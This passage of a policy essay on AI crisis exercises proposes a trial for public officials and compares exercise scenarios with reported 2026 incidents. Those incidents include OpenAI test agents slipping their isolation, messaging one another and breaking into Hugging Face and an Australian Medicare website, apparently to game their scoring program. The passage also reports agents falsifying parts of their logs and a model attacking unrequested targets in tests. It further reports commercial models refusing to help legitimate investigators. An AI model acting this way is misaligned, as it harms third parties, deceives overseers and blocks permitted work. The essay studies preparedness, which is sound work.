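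Researchers would recruit 124 public agencies from several countries, each with a team of four officials. They would randomly assign half the agencies to a morning like the one in the worked schedule, with the organisers' staff playing the company and other outside roles. The other half would spend the same morning reading the scenario and discussing what their government should do, without roles or injects. Both groups would get the same summary of their country's laws and end with a debrief. Assigning whole agencies would make it less likely that colleagues pass what they learned to the other group, as they did in Manchester.

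Three months later, every team would face a new crisis, in which a company plans to publish the weights of an AGI system the next morning. Each team would have three hours to draft an order and name a law that supports it, or explain correctly why no law does. Lawyers would mark the answers without knowing which group each team belonged to. The researchers would publish their main measure and the marking rules before the trial, so that they could not later pick whichever result looked best.

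The number of agencies a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If 40% of the reading teams passed and the exercise raised this to 65%, researchers would need about 62 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four officials per team, that comes to 496 officials, fewer than the 580 players in Schneider and colleagues' game, although officials are harder to recruit than a mixture of students and professionals. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more teams. This trial would probably miss a gain of only five percentage points, but a gain that small might not justify the extra work of running an exercise.

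The researchers would also measure two possible side effects, unwarranted confidence and alarm. Before and after the morning session, participants would rate their confidence and estimate the probability of several AI events happening within a year. If the exercise raised confidence but not the pass rate, officials might stop looking for help and be worse off in that respect. After the year, the researchers could compare the estimates with what had happened to see whether the exercise had made participants better forecasters or only more alarmed.

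After a year, the researchers would check whether each agency had changed a plan, arranged technical help or asked for a new legal power. British officials did not finish acting on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, and a trial that tested only individuals could miss this failure, which is the most common one for exercises. If a real AI incident affected enough of the agencies in the meantime, the researchers could also use records of who made each decision and when to compare how the two groups handled it.

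## The AI events of 2026 compared with the exercises

RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. In September, Australia learned that another such agent had got into a government website. Nobody died in either incident, and both began at the same company, but we can still compare some of the players' difficulties with what companies and officials did.

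### A week to identify the attacker

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and it meant to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. Judging by their logs, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

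The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Three days later it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had told law enforcement and worked out that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know whose they were. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download, but not that the agents might be part of a developer's own test.

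OpenAI did not suspect itself either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about its own network led OpenAI's staff to files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

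Attribution therefore took a week from the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, the same length as the gap between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. It depended on two companies comparing what they had found. A foreign intelligence service would not have contacted its victim to compare credentials, so a week may be close to the best case. Logs may also be less reliable in future. Wijk and colleagues examined agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

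As the players would have expected, Hugging Face responded differently once it knew who was responsible. It had reported a crime, but on 21 July its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), and the companies investigated together. Smith and colleagues were right to treat origin and intent as separate questions, because the intent took longer to establish. OpenAI said at first that its models were trying to get the answers to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly studying the scoring program.

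The players had also argued that defenders would need AI during such a crisis. Hugging Face's analysts needed it to search more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. An organiser could now add an inject in which the models refuse to help the defenders.

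### The warnings that came first

OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier, and its technical report on the incident describes three. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the store offline, changed the credentials and let the tests resume two days later. The incident-response managers did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another.

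This account comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but its handling of the incident was outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Two of them work at METR, a testing organisation that they acknowledge depends on good relations with AI companies. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, dismissed them as "hand-picked investigators". But OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had missed, so the three warnings are probably real, though there may have been others.

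Robot Insurgency would not have prepared anyone for 27 June, because it begins after the agents have escaped. A more useful exercise for a developer would start with an engineer on call, an ambiguous alert and a test that colleagues want to finish. The engineer would have to say what evidence would justify stopping the test. Officials in RAND's European exercises faced a similar problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis.

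### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It copied some non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

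OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of earlier tests. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff read it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard on 19 September, along with the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

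| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices | By 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The head of government's office or advisers know | By 23 July | 19 September |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days between the break-in and the call to the prime minister's office. Even a perfectly rehearsed Australian government could have saved only the other nine. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the government might never have found out by itself (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Dependence on the developer also troubled the European officials, but Australia's was more severe because the European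 officials at least knew that something was wrong.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. The company wanted to understand the facts first, and its staff saw the break-in as a technical matter to discuss with other technical people. A cheap exercise could have exposed both habits. A facilitator who followed the Australian guide would have asked whom the company would tell, at what address, and who would read the message. OpenAI has since changed its practice. Kwon said it had reported a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

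During the nine days inside government, Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and concentrated on fixing the website, which was reasonable for a technical fault. Nobody there had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had the relevant expertise, until a minister's adviser suggested it on 19 September, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider making developers report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models independently, and to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).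 British ministers took much longer to act on Exercise Cygnus, so a minor real incident may have moved a government faster than a large simulated disaster did. However, the Australian government does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027, and it has kept the review's findings secret, so other countries cannot learn much from them.

### What incidents without deaths can test

The two incidents are good evidence about how quickly people notice an intrusion, trace it and tell others. They are much weaker evidence about the night of the attack case, since no minister had to decide whether to stop every delivery van in a city, no crowd began smashing machines, and no president considered mobilising against China. They also can't establish whether officials would pass on news of forty deaths within minutes or be so overwhelmed that it took them longer.

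The agents also did not escape in the way the players imagined. They still ran on OpenAI's computers, even while they used other companies' servers, and OpenAI could turn them off. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents have spread around the world.

But smaller incidents may matter more than the exercises assume. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that damaging accidents well short of catastrophe may become a permanent feature of a world full of AI agents, because failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways that nobody foresees. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If Jackson is right, officials also need to practise finding the serious report in a steady stream of mostly trivial ones.

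### Two decisions about Astra

The deployment case has no exact counterpart in 2026, but OpenAI made two decisions that resemble parts of it. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. Officials who first heard of the danger from the announcement would have had less than the 64 hours in the deployment case. But OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out this rating, so attentive officials had 27 days before the release.

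OpenAI also compromised between releasing a model and withholding it. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Players in an exercise on the deployment case could consider the same compromise, but they would have to judge whether users could get around the refusals, which is an engineering question.

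The second decision was the opposite. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The company in the worked schedule gets a similar result, a failed stop test, but deploys anyway.

No government is publicly known to have ordered, forbidden or formally approved either decision. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *The Next Web* reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published this result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. American officials may also have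 examined the model. They run a voluntary review of new models, but much of it is secret, as Coleman (2026) complains in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. Their role was far less visible in September than in June, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 doesn't show that companies can be left to restrain themselves, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure. By late September, it had apologised for one incident after another, Congress was asking questions, and it had paused the training of its most capable models. A company with a clean record and a rival one week behind might have interpreted the same test results more favourably. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* saw companies stress safety to governments and neglect it in private, and the shelving is one real counterexample to that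 pattern.

### Three things the players asked for

#### A channel to Beijing

The Robot Insurgency players wanted an established way to talk to China about a rogue AI before they needed one. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios and Reuters. The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November.

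This is the closest match between the players' requests and later events, although nothing suggests that the exercises led to it. The channel would have had limited use in July. Until the 20th, nobody in Washington could have told Beijing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). During the uncertain week, an American official could still have used the channel to ask whether China had seen similar attacks, or to assure it that the United States had not ordered any. Such an exchange would be useful if the victim were a Chinese bank.

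Senior people can also meet without exchanging the important fact. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company's email arrived. The security team had known of the break-in for weeks. A test of the US-China channel should therefore begin with an engineer who has a worrying log file, and measure how long the news takes to reach the person who would make the call.

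#### Independent assessment of models

Governments have a mixed record on testing frontier models. Britain's institute can test them before release, and Australia has promised its new regulator similar powers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published more than 40 evaluations when officials told it in June to stop publishing them, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the little-known site The Standing. National security agencies were to take over the evaluations under a classified system.

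If that account is correct, a president may be no worse informed than before, and secret assessments might even be franker. But others need these assessments too. Services Australia could not have consulted a classified American report about the agent on its website. Nor could a state attorney general, or a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, consult such a report.

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers invited by OpenAI carried out the independent assessment. OpenAI extended their access twice when they asked for fuller data, and the researchers consider this an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for a company that wants to cooperate, but the players had asked for a capability that the government could use when a company does not want to cooperate.

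#### Plans for a shutdown

The players doubted that a government could shut down selected machines across a country. In July, OpenAI had trouble finding every running copy of a model on its own machines. It blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that model family had stopped. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

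OpenAI owned the computers, employed the engineers and wanted the model shut down. A police force facing several reluctant companies would have none of these advantages. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill on AI kill switches, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office. A kill switch is of little use if the developer does not know where every copy of the model is running, so legislators could also require developers to keep a current list of copies. Inspectors could test the list by asking a company to find and stop a harmless model within an hour.

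### Companies rehearse the aftermath

The AI companies' private rehearsals for a catastrophe, which Axios reported in October 2026, may reflect more than routine caution. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, but many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months (Ya Libnan). These insiders know the technology better than most people, but they have also spent time imagining disasters in detail, which tends to make disasters seem more likely. Later stories, such as Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, mostly repeat Axios's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

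The planners believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they assume Democrats would move quickly after a catastrophe. Their wish to influence the resulting laws is legitimate up to a point, because engineers at these companies know things that legislators need to know, and a law drafted in anger may be a bad one. The danger is that only the companies will have a draft ready after a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the quality of the rules that follow a crisis to depend on what people have prepared, which would include drafts written in a company's interest.

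OpenAI's recent positions suggest that such a draft might leave out mandatory outside audits. In Sydney, Kwon supported mandatory reporting of incidents. In the United States, the company has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a company chooses which facts to include in its own report, while an auditor can look for the facts it left out. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. The article appeared on 9 September, the same day, San Francisco time, that OpenAI sent its email to the inbox in Australia.

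Legislators could prepare for this with their own exercise. The organiser would give them the attack case and, the next morning, a well-written bill from the developer whose model was involved. They would have two hours to find what the bill left out.
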